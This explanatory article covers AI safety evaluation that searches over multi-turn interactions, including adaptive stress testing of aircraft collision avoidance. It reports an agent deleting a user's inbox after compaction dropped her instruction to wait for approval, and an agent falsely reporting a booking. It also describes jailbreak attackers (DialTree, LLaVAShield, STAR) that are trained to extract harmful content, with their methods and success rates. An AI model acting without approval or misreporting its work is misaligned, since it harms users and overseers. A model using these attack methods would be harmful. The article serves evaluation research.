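# AI safety evaluation by searching over interactions instead of sampling prompts

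## What it means to search over interactions

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for behaviour that could do harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. The simplest evaluations give a chatbot a fixed list of prompts and grade each answer. That works for a system that answers once and stops. But many AI systems are now agents, in which a language model works on a task by calling software tools and reading what they return, often over many steps. An agent can pass every test on the list and still behave harmfully after a particular sequence of messages and tool results. So some evaluators search through possible sequences for ones that lead to harmful behaviour.

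Such a sequence occurred in the email of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue's agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox before it deleted her real one. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and do nothing until she agreed. By her account, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses the earlier part of a long interaction to save space, and the condensed version left out her instruction. Nobody was attacking the agent, and no single message would have exposed the problem, because it required a large inbox, then compaction, then another chance to delete.

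Suppose a company wants to test a similar office agent, the *target*, before its staff use it. A second AI model, the *auditor*, plays both the user and the mail system, so it controls everything the target sees. The auditor builds its scenario from a *seed*, a short written instruction such as "see whether the agent deletes mail without permission". One complete run is a *rollout*, and its full record, with every message, model output, tool call and tool result, is a *trajectory*. A *judge* (a model, a program or a person) then decides whether the trajectory contains the behaviour sought. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the documentation of an auditing tool, also describes the roles of target, auditor and judge.

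The judge needs more than the agent's own account. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database has no reservation. A judge of the email agent should therefore check the mailbox. If the mail is gone and nobody approved the deletion, the trajectory is a *witness*, a demonstration that the failure can be reached.

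### The tree of possible interactions

In a ten-turn test, the auditor might choose among five moves at each turn: answer the target's question, change the subject, have an urgent email arrive, return an error from the mail server, or return a very long list of messages. The target responds, and the auditor chooses again. The possible interactions form a tree. The opening request is the root, each turn adds five branches to the end of every path, and each complete path from root to tip is one trajectory. There are 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 paths, so running them all one after another, at a minute per rollout, would take more than 18 years. An eleventh turn would multiply the number of paths by five.

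This count is still too low, because the target's replies also vary by chance. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree that alternates between the model's output and the environment's response. If the email agent had just two plausible replies to every move, there would be ten billion paths. Ten turns is not unusually many. The 1,000 agent trajectories in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) average nine turns, and in some of them a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later.

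A search can save effort because many paths in the tree share a beginning. If the tester learns that three of the five opening moves don't lead to a failure, the search can skip 5,859,375 paths. But if there is no sign of a failure until the last turn, a search will do about as well as picking paths at random.

### Fixed prompts, repeated rollouts and search

With fixed prompts, the tester writes the inputs in advance and gives every model the same ones. This takes few resources and makes models easy to compare, but the inputs cannot adapt to a model's responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that fixed prompts quickly lose effectiveness as newer models appear. One of their tasks checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists that it is wrong. A published set of 73 test conversations from February 2024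 produced this failure in about 21% of cases on one model, but in 0 to 1.4% of cases on four newer ones.

The same researchers then trained a small language model to write the user's turns, and rewarded it whenever the target gave in. After a few thousand queries, this search produced the failure in 21 to 52% of cases on those four models (taking the better of two versions of the method for each). The weakness was still there, but the old script no longer exposed it. On a task about remembering a preference the user had stated earlier, however, the fixed script did better than the search on three of five models, with 35 to 40% against 20 to 25%. That task had only 20 test conversations, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that people can write tests for weaknesses that a search fails to find.

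Repeated independent rollouts, in contrast, start from the same point many times, and no run affects the next. They are useful because a language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a prompt in one run and comply with it in another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 runs of the same prompt and found that the two agreed 92.5% of the time. Even a majority verdict can hide failures, since a prompt that fails in 2 of 20 runs counts as safe. Reducing the randomness does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word.

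In a search, the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Say the email agent hesitates when it is told that the mailbox is nearly full. The auditor can go back to that point and continue in several different ways, which is called *branching* or rollback, or it can start new rollouts that reach the same point sooner. An auditor that only replies to the target's last message isn't searching, because the outcome of one attempt doesn't change its choice of the next. A search can also explore the target's own possible outputs instead of steering the user's side. Lin and colleagues do this, and argue that it should replace sampling as the measure of agent safety.

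### What sampling misses

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who does 100 runs will therefore miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time (0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.905). A company whose staff start 100,000 sessions a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were above 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one failure with a probability of about 95% or more, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound after *n* runs without a failure.

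| Independent runs | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | 95% upper bound if all runs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.03% |

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this limit in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, when they compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a version trained further to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand rollouts of each typically showed no failure. That gave the same upper bound on the failure rate for both versions, about 0.15%, so the test could not show whether the extra training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to settle that by counting failures directly.

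The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure and that the runs resemble real use. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If an AI judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Yue's weeks of clean runs involved small inboxes, so they put a ceiling on the failure rate there but not in large inboxes.

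### Three questions

An evaluation may test whether a failure can be reached, or estimate how likely it is or how many kinds of failure there are. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation have long treated these as separate questions. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks: finding any sequence of events that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely such sequence, and estimating the probability of failure. They handle variety separately, through measures of *coverage*, which describe how much of the space of possible situations the tests have reached.

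Finding one interaction that leads to a failure proves that the failure can be reached. This matters even for a very rare failure if someone might look for it, because an attacker can deliberately choose moves that ordinary users rarely make. A search that finds no failure proves much less, unless it has covered the whole tree of possible interactions.

The witness does not show how likely the failure is, because a search targets failures and finds far more of them than ordinary use would. Suppose the email agent fails only when the inbox is huge, and then half the time. If 1 in 500 real sessions has a huge inbox, the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A search that adapts to this pattern might use a huge inbox in half of its 500 rollouts and record 125 failures, a failure rate of 25%, or 250 times the true rate.

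The distortion can be corrected if its size is known. Corso and colleagues describe the standard method, importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Here the weight is (1/500) ÷ (1/2) = 1/250, and 125 × 1/250 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 1,000. When an auditor improvises in plain language, either probability is rarely known. Nobody has a good estimate of how often real users would say what the auditor said, and the auditor's choices change as it learns. Those changes also make its rollouts depend on one another, so the 3/*n* bound does not apply to a search that finds no failures.

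Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails by deliberately making the failure more frequent, then calculating back to the real rate. They combine the word-by-word probabilities of the model before and after its extra training to reverse the effect of that training, and go further in the same direction until the failure is common. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of direct measurement. The method needs the full probabilities of both versions of the model, which developers have but outside testers of a commercial system usually do not. It also requires someone to have specified the failure in advance.

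A search rewarded for finding failures tends to repeat whatever worked, so two hundred failures may all reflect one weakness. Huang and colleagues saw their trained questioner settle on a single pattern, a sudden accusation that the model had just said something wrong. When they trained separate questioners on separate examples, different patterns appeared, including some with low success rates that a single search maximizing its score would have dropped. The number of kinds of failure also depends on how the tester classifies them. Li and colleagues sort unsafe trajectories by 8 sources of risk, 14 modes of failure and 10 types of harm, and a coarser scheme would yield fewer kinds from the same records.

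### The parts of a search

Every search design has to fix what may be varied, what guides the search, when it stops and who judges.

The search can find only failures that arise from what it is allowed to vary. For the email agent, that could be the user's messages, the contents of the inbox, the errors from the mail server, or the randomness in the agent's own replies. If the inbox always holds 50 messages, the search cannot find Yue's failure. If the search can vary too much, it produces meaningless failures, such as those caused by responses no mail server would return. Testers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty with simulated traffic, and Corso and colleagues describe penalties that keep the other drivers within the traffic laws.

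The search is usually guided by a score that measures how close a trajectory came to failing. For aircraft, this can be the smallest distance between two planes. For the email agent, scoring only whether it deleted emails gives little guidance, since nearly every rollout gets the same score. A graded scale works better, with increasing scores for proposing a deletion, preparing one without asking, and carrying it out. If the score also rewards likely events, the search will favor failures that could plausibly happen in use.

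A search may stop at the first witness, when further rollouts add little to coverage, or when it reaches its *search budget*, the limit on turns, branches, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time or likelihood. Stopping at the first witness is enough to show that a failure is reachable, but not to show how many kinds of failure there are.

The judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in ordinary sampling, because the search favors whatever the judge marks as a failure, even wrongly. Such mistakes can be common. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score in Li and colleagues' tests, yet its results imply that it flagged about 200 of the 503 safe trajectories as unsafe. Their collection is meant to be hard and newer models may do better, but even at a much lower error rate, false alarms would far outnumber real failures that occur 1 time in 1,000. For the email agent,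 a short program that compares the mailbox before and after each rollout and checks for the user's approval would avoid most of these errors. It would miss an agent that left the existing mail unchanged but forwarded a confidential message to the wrong person.

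## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when one comes too close. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. The engineers who tested ACAS X prototypes looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

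Random simulation finds near-collisions slowly. In about six million simulated encounters, one prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000, so it takes thousands of runs to produce a single failure. With enough computing, random simulation can estimate the rate well, but it gives engineers few failures to study.

Adaptive stress testing, a method from Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, searches for the *most likely* path to a failure. Searching for just any collision would not have helped much, because failures are almost always reachable if someone else behaves badly enough, as they point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

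### The search as a decision problem

The simulator contains the system under test and its environment, including the other aircraft and the pilots. The searcher treats the simulator as a black box, so it does not need access to the internals of ACAS X. At each time step the searcher chooses a *disturbance* *x*, which can be any random event that affects the encounter, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. A probability model, *p*(*x* | *s*), gives the likelihood of each disturbance when the simulation is in state *s*. The searcher looks for the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the largest product of these likelihoods.

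Lee and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of decisions made in sequence. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor from 0 to 1, which reduces the value of later rewards when it is below 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the searcher chooses the actions, which are the disturbances, and ACAS X is part of the world that responds to them. The discount factor is 1, so late steps count as much as early ones.

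The reward has three cases:

- If the run ends in a failure, the searcher receives a fixed bonus, *R*<sub>E</sub>.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −*d*, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- At every step before the end, it receives log *p*(*x* | *s*).

The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure. The reward also adds the logarithms of the probabilities along a path, which gives the logarithm of their product. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely.

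Take a made-up encounter of three steps, with a bonus of 100 and distances in feet:

| Path | Likelihood of each disturbance | Product | Sum of natural logs | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the pilots turn gently toward each other and collide | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.30 | +100 | 97.70 |
| B: level flight, then a sudden dive and a collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | −4.82 | +100 | 95.18 |
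| C: level flight, and a miss by 608 feet | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 | −608 | −608.32 |

Path A scores highest, about 2.51 above path B, because it is about 12 times likelier and 2.51 is the logarithm of that ratio. The bonus doesn't affect the ranking of A and B, but it can affect where C ranks. With no bonus and distances in nautical miles, path C would miss by 0.1 and score −0.42, higher than both collisions, so the search would favor uneventful flights. The gap between the bonus and the penalty therefore has to be large. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) ensures this by subtracting a large constant from the score of every run that ends without a failure.

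They also explain that the most likely failure is worth finding because its probability is an upper limit on that of every other failure path. But the limit applies to each path separately. A thousand paths with a probability of one in a million each add up to one in a thousand, and estimating that total takes another method, such as importance sampling. The limit is also invalid if the search misses the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

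### Monte Carlo tree search

To maximize the reward, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. It builds the tree of possible paths a little at a time and spends most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far. Each iteration has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search follows branches already in the tree. At each node it picks the disturbance with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average reward that has followed this disturbance, *N* is the number of visits to the node, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the disturbance there, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors untried options.
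2. *Expansion.* When the search reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point as a new node.
3. *Simulation.* From the new node, it plays the encounter to the end with random disturbances.
4. *Back-propagation.* It uses the resulting reward to update *Q* and the visit counts at every node along the path.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One disturbance, tried 90 times, has an average reward of −900, and another, tried 10 times, has an average of −930. With *c* = 100, the value used for ACAS X, the second term adds 23 to the first disturbance and 68 to the second. The scores are then −877 and −862, so the search tries the second one again, although its average is worse. If its rewards stay low, its second term shrinks as it is tried more, and the search returns to the first.

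This works only if the search tries the same disturbance more than once. A pilot's turn rate can take any value in a range, so a search that drew a new value on every visit could never determine which values were good. *Progressive widening* limits the number of disturbances at a node to about *kN*<sup>α</sup> after *N* visits, and the search retries existing disturbances until the limit allows a new one. With the published settings, *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 4 disturbances after 10 visits and 25 after 100.

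The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the searcher could not save a promising moment and return to it. Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling only the simulator's random seed, the number that sets a computer's random number generator (unrelated to the written seed that an auditor starts from). The same list of random seeds always produces the same encounter, so the searcher can return to any earlier point by replaying the list from the beginning, and anyone with the simulator can reproduce a failure in the same way. After each step the simulator returns only the likelihood of what happened, whether it was a failure, and the miss distance. Because neighboring random seeds produce unrelated disturbances, the search cannot make small adjustments, such as having a pilot turn slightly harder. It can only keep the start of a path and draw a new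 continuation.

The survey of black-box safety validation by Corso and colleagues covers tree search as one of several options. General optimization methods adjust a whole sequence of disturbances and require very little from the simulator, but their search space grows exponentially with the length of the run. Path-planning methods reuse pieces of earlier runs, which usually requires exact replay or a simulator that can start from any state. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose disturbances. It handles randomness and long runs well but can need very many simulations.

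Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, chose this last option for ships. Their network steers several other vessels toward a ship with a collision avoidance system, and it uses past observations to make up for the parts of the simulator that are hidden from it. It learns from many traffic situations, so testers can swap in another version of the avoidance system without starting again.

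### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues drew starting positions for 100 encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, built from radar data. The searcher controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and any later change after three. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found a near-collision in 18 of the 100. For the other 82, it is unclear whether no failure was reachable or the search missed one.

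In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random simulation equal computing time on the same laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none. Because the 18% comes from a search, it is not a failure rate. It is about a thousand times the probability that random simulation gave for a later prototype.

Many of the failures involved bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In others, pilots first moved against the instruction, or flew level and then suddenly accelerated toward the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged that their model, though built from radar data, overestimated the likelihood of these rare, sudden maneuvers, because real pilots get an earlier traffic warning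 that the simulator left out.

The search also covered 100 encounters among three aircraft and found near-collisions in 25. Some of these exposed a design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it, but the search found it without being directed to it.

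Lee and colleagues then ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. The search covered 2,700 starting positions and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. These paths came from 10 and 22 starting positions respectively, which is probably the better comparison because paths with the same start may be nearly identical. Both counts agree with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer. The work became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

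### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A likely failure is not always informative. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two self-driving cars approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on either side. They set the search to find 25 failures, and in all 25 the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The car could not have prevented this, but the reward did not distinguish such failures from ones the car caused.

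One repair to the reward uses the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety driving rules, which specify safe distances and how hard a car must brake when it gets too close. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the time. In a simpler test with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions found with the original reward were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

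The other repair rewards variety by giving a new failure a larger bonus the further its path lies from those of earlier failures. With this bonus, the 25 failures in the crosswalk test with two cars included 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. A pedestrian was still at fault in the remaining 15. The two repairs might work better together, but Corso, Du and colleagues left that for later work. Rewarding variety also means that the path with the highest reward may no longer be the most likely one. Without a measure of coverage, nobody can say how many types of failure are still missing.

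### What conversations lack

Adaptive stress testing depends on an agreed model of how likely each disturbance is. For aircraft, engineers can build one from radar records of how often pilots turn or climb, even if they argue about its details. No such model exists for the messages, documents and tool results that an AI agent receives. Even a company's logs of past conversations will almost never contain the exact message an auditor writes on the sixth turn of a conversation.

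The method also needs a definition of failure that a program can check. Here, failure means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and the same distances show how close a safe run came to failing. Some agent failures are nearly as easy to define, such as deleting mail without approval. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful usually depends on who is asking and why, and there is no obvious way to measure how close harmless advice came to being harmful.

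*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models by training one model to write text that would lead another to continue with something unsafe. It measured the likelihood of a disturbance by the probability that the target model itself would write that text, and failure by the score of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 rated 39% of the continuations from Llama 3.1 8B as unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best of four alternative methods.

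Both substitutes differ somewhat from the original. The search finds text that the model is likely to write, which may not be what users are likely to send. The targets were also raw models that continue text and had not been trained to act as assistants. Llama Guard both guided the search and graded the results, so its mistakes could inflate the success rate.

The tree search itself is easier to transfer to language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses it to find their failures, with a complete test case at each node instead of a moment in an encounter. Its selection rule favors test cases that have led to many failures or that the search has rarely visited. The rule needs no model of what users are likely to do, but it doesn't indicate which failures they are likely to meet.

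## DialTree: tree search over conversations

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had one language model try to provoke a chatbot into offensive replies, in conversations of up to eight messages per side. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognize offensive text, scored every reply. The researchers generated 4,000 conversations with each of three ways of provoking the chatbot, and 4,000 more with a simulated user who wasn't trying to provoke it. With all three methods of provocation, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on.

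The chatbot was also more likely to give an offensive reply if all its earlier replies had been offensive. It may have imitated those replies, or some conversations may have covered topics that made it offensive throughout. The data don't show which explanation is right, because nobody changed a conversation's history while keeping the rest the same. The study also sampled conversations instead of searching over them.

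*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, October 2025) introduces DialTree, which adds a search. It uses trees of conversations to train an *attacker*, an auditor whose only task is to get the target to write something it should refuse to write.

### Growing and pruning the tree

Each tree starts from a goal, which describes the harmful content the attacker should obtain. The attacker knows the goal, but the target sees only the conversation. At each turn:

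1. The attacker writes four candidate messages for every conversation still in progress, each with some private reasoning about what to try.
2. The target replies to each candidate, so one conversation becomes four.
3. A safety classifier called HarmAug-Guard scores each reply from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. A score above 0.5 counts as a success and ends that branch.
4. Three pruning rules thin out the other branches.

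The format rule removes a branch if the attacker left out either the reasoning or the message. The topic rule removes a branch if another classifier gives more than a 10% probability that the message contradicts the goal. If more than 32 branches remain, the last rule keeps 32 of them at random.

The tree stops after five turns. Without pruning, it could contain 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 complete conversations. Each conversation left after pruning gets a reward of 1 if any reply in it counted as a success, and 0 otherwise.

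### Why a shared history helps

The attacker learns through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each conversation's reward with the average for the same goal. Training makes the attacker's messages more likely if they come from conversations with above-average rewards and less likely if they come from those with below-average rewards.

Suppose the attacker writes two candidates per turn. Five turns then produce 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 conversations, 16 with opening A and 16 with opening B. If 7 conversations succeed with opening A and 1 succeeds with opening B, the average reward is 8/32 = 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The total is +3 for opening A (7 × 0.75 − 9 × 0.25) and −3 for opening B (1 × 0.75 − 15 × 0.25), so the attacker learns to prefer A.

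In this tree, each opening has 16 continuations. With 32 separate conversations, each opening would probably be different and have only one outcome, so it would be hard to tell whether a failure was due to the opening or to a later message. The tree also allows close comparisons, since two branches can share four turns and differ only in the fifth. A single pair is still weak evidence because the target's replies are partly random.

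Sharing earlier turns also reduces the number of replies needed from the target. The tree in this example needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62, while 32 separate five-turn conversations would need 160.

### How much the tree contributes

The attacker was a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues first trained it on 397 example conversations, because without them it often refused to act as an attacker. They then trained it on 500 goals against one small target, Llama 3.2 1B, and tested it on 200 new goals against 12 other targets. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of goals for which the GPT-4o judge gave a reply the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

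DialTree's success rate averaged 81.5% across the targets, ranging from 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B to 90% on GPT-4.1 mini, with 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best of the eight alternatives was X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan the conversation together. It averaged about 37%. DialTree's attacker sent fewer than three messages per goal on average, while two of the alternatives, PAIR and TAP, needed about 40, even though TAP also searches a tree, made up of single prompts. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

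A trained attacker that holds one conversation per goal achieved DialTree's 81.5% success rate. Guo and colleagues turned off the tree search during the test to limit the number of messages, so the tree could affect the result only through training. A high success rate does not show that the tree was responsible, because one method can beat another for several reasons. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks such attacks into components, lists better prompts, better control of the conversation and a larger search budget as possibilities.

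Their other experiments make it possible to separate the two. Ten of the targets appear in all of them:

| How the attacker was trained | Average success rate on the ten targets |
|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 43.9% |
| Then rewards from separate conversations, 200 goals | 68.8% |
| Then rewards from trees with two candidates per turn, 200 goals | 77.3% |
| Then rewards from trees with four candidates per turn, 500 goals | 85.3% |

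Training with rewards added about 25 points to the success rate without any tree, and the tree added another 8.5. The tree's gain is uncertain because results vary between training runs. When Guo and colleagues trained the full version five times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 3 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 11 on Grok 4. They give only one figure per method and target when comparing the tree with separate conversations. The tree did better on nine targets and tied on the tenth, but the same trained attacker faced all ten, so one lucky training run could have raised every result.

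Pruning seems to have mattered more than branching. On three targets, the attacker trained on pruned trees averaged 76.2%. Without the format and topic rules, it averaged 51.2%, slightly below the 53.2% it averaged before training on any rewards. An attacker trained on separate conversations instead of trees, with both rules in place, reached 66.3%.

Adding branches did not always produce more varied conversations. Guo and colleagues measured how much the wording of the training conversations overlapped. The overlap fell from 0.55 with one candidate per turn to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight. Overlap in wording does not show how many kinds of failure the attacker found.

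### Using later turns to choose a branch

DialTree extends every branch that survives pruning, and when there are too many it drops some at random. It never uses the results of later turns to choose an earlier point to return to. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that found near-collisions in ACAS X. It searches over conversations that include images, to collect unsafe examples for training a moderation model.

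From the chosen point in the tree, their attacker sends one message and the target replies. GPT-4o then scores all the target's replies so far from 1 to 5. The search plays the conversation a few turns further, rescales the last score to lie between 0 and 1, and adds it to the record of every earlier point on the path. The next iteration follows the branches with the highest value of

(1 − β) · *Q*/*N* + β · *B* + *a* · *P* · √*M* / (1 + *N*)

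Here *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *M* the number of visits to the point it branches from, and *Q*/*N* the average result of continuing the conversation along the branch. *B* is the best score found further down the branch, and *P* is the score at the branch's latest reply. The constants β and *a* set the weight of each part.

Suppose two branches have four visits each, and β and *a* are both 0.5. The first branch has a fairly harmless latest reply (2 out of 5, so *P* = 0.25), but its continuations average 0.5 and one reached the maximum of 1. The second has a more harmful latest reply (*P* = 0.5), but its continuations average 0.25 and never exceeded 0.5. The formula gives about 0.82 for the first and 0.52 for the second, so the search extends the first branch because its continuations have been more harmful, even though its latest reply is safer.

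This search found a harmful conversation for 52% of the 60 goals on GPT-5 mini, 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These rates aren't comparable with DialTree's, because a goal counts here if any conversation in the search succeeded, while DialTree's attacker had one conversation per goal. Huang, Peng and colleagues analyzed the effects of images and length, but they didn't compare the tree with a simpler search on the same budget, so the results don't show how much the tree helped.

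### Do longer conversations reveal new failures?

Several of these studies report more failures in longer conversations. DialTree's success rate rose as Guo and colleagues raised the turn limit from one to five, then fell slightly at seven. In LLaVAShield's unsafe conversations, the average harmfulness score rose until about turn six, then leveled off, though few conversations lasted that long. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with six-turn conversations that have the same harmful goals, and reports increases of up to 44.8% in the five categories where single prompts did worst. Choosing those categories exaggerates the gain, since single prompts probably did badly in some of them by chance.

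A simpler explanation is that each extra turn gives the target another chance to fail, so one long conversation might reveal no more than several short ones.

The best data on conversation length come from *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner. The researchers wrote 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character and one harmful behaviour to test for. For each of ten models, they generated a new conversation from every setting at each of four lengths. A judge marked a conversation unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed the behaviour.

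| Turns | Unsafe conversations | Upper limit for repeated one-turn tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 35.7% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 43.7% |

The last column applies the formula for independent runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to each model's one-turn rate and averages the results. This average is an upper limit because the formula assumes that every setting is equally likely to produce a failure. If some settings always produced a failure and the others never did, repeating the one-turn test would find no new failures.

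The increase with length is thus no greater than repetition alone could produce. Only MiniMax-M3 exceeded its limit at seven turns (18.5% against 17.0%), and that difference is small enough to be chance. Long conversations may still reveal new failures, because actually repeating the one-turn test could give a result far below the limit. A tester could check this by running the one-turn test seven times for each setting and seeing which settings produce failures only in longer conversations.

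Liao and colleagues also report that 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations first became unsafe after the first turn. This implies that about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations failed on turn one, less than half the 9.8% rate in the one-turn test. The two rates should be about equal, since the published instructions for the simulated user do not mention the conversation's length. Perhaps the judge, when asked for evidence, quoted a later and clearer example. If 9.8% of the seven-turn conversations failed on turn one, the 84% figure would drop to about 65%.

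In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation history directly. Their framework, STAR, sets up a role-play and adapts its messages to the target's replies for up to seven turns. They kept the final message the same and changed what came before it. When they shuffled the earlier exchanges, the target complied much less often. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially near the end of the conversation or in place of the first exchange. Because the final message was fixed, an extra chance to fail cannot explain these drops. Some of the reduction might occur because any change to a successful conversation makes it less effective, but the results are good evidence that history matters.

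Most of the failures did not require the conversation history, though. On Llama 3 8B, STAR succeeded for 94% of goals in one benchmark. Removing the history, so that each message started a new conversation, lowered the rate by 25.5%, to about 70%.

Nearly all of the drop in the target's resistance came with STAR's first turn, which reworded the harmful request and set up the role-play. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a pattern in Llama's internal activity that is associated with refusing. Its strength was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about zero after the third. A tester with a fixed budget might therefore find more by varying the opening than by adding turns.

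STAR also replaces the target's refusals in the conversation record with harmless filler. This requires programmatic access to the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, so most users may be unable to reproduce some of the failures STAR finds.

### When the search finds the classifier's mistakes

A search is more likely to favor its judge's mistakes when training settles on one pattern. Perez and colleagues used rewards to train a model to write single questions. A classifier labeled more than 40% of the replies offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. If the classifier is wrong about such a pattern, most of the reported failures are false. They recommended having people or other classifiers check the results. They considered missed failures even worse than false alarms, because a whole kind of failure can go unnoticed.

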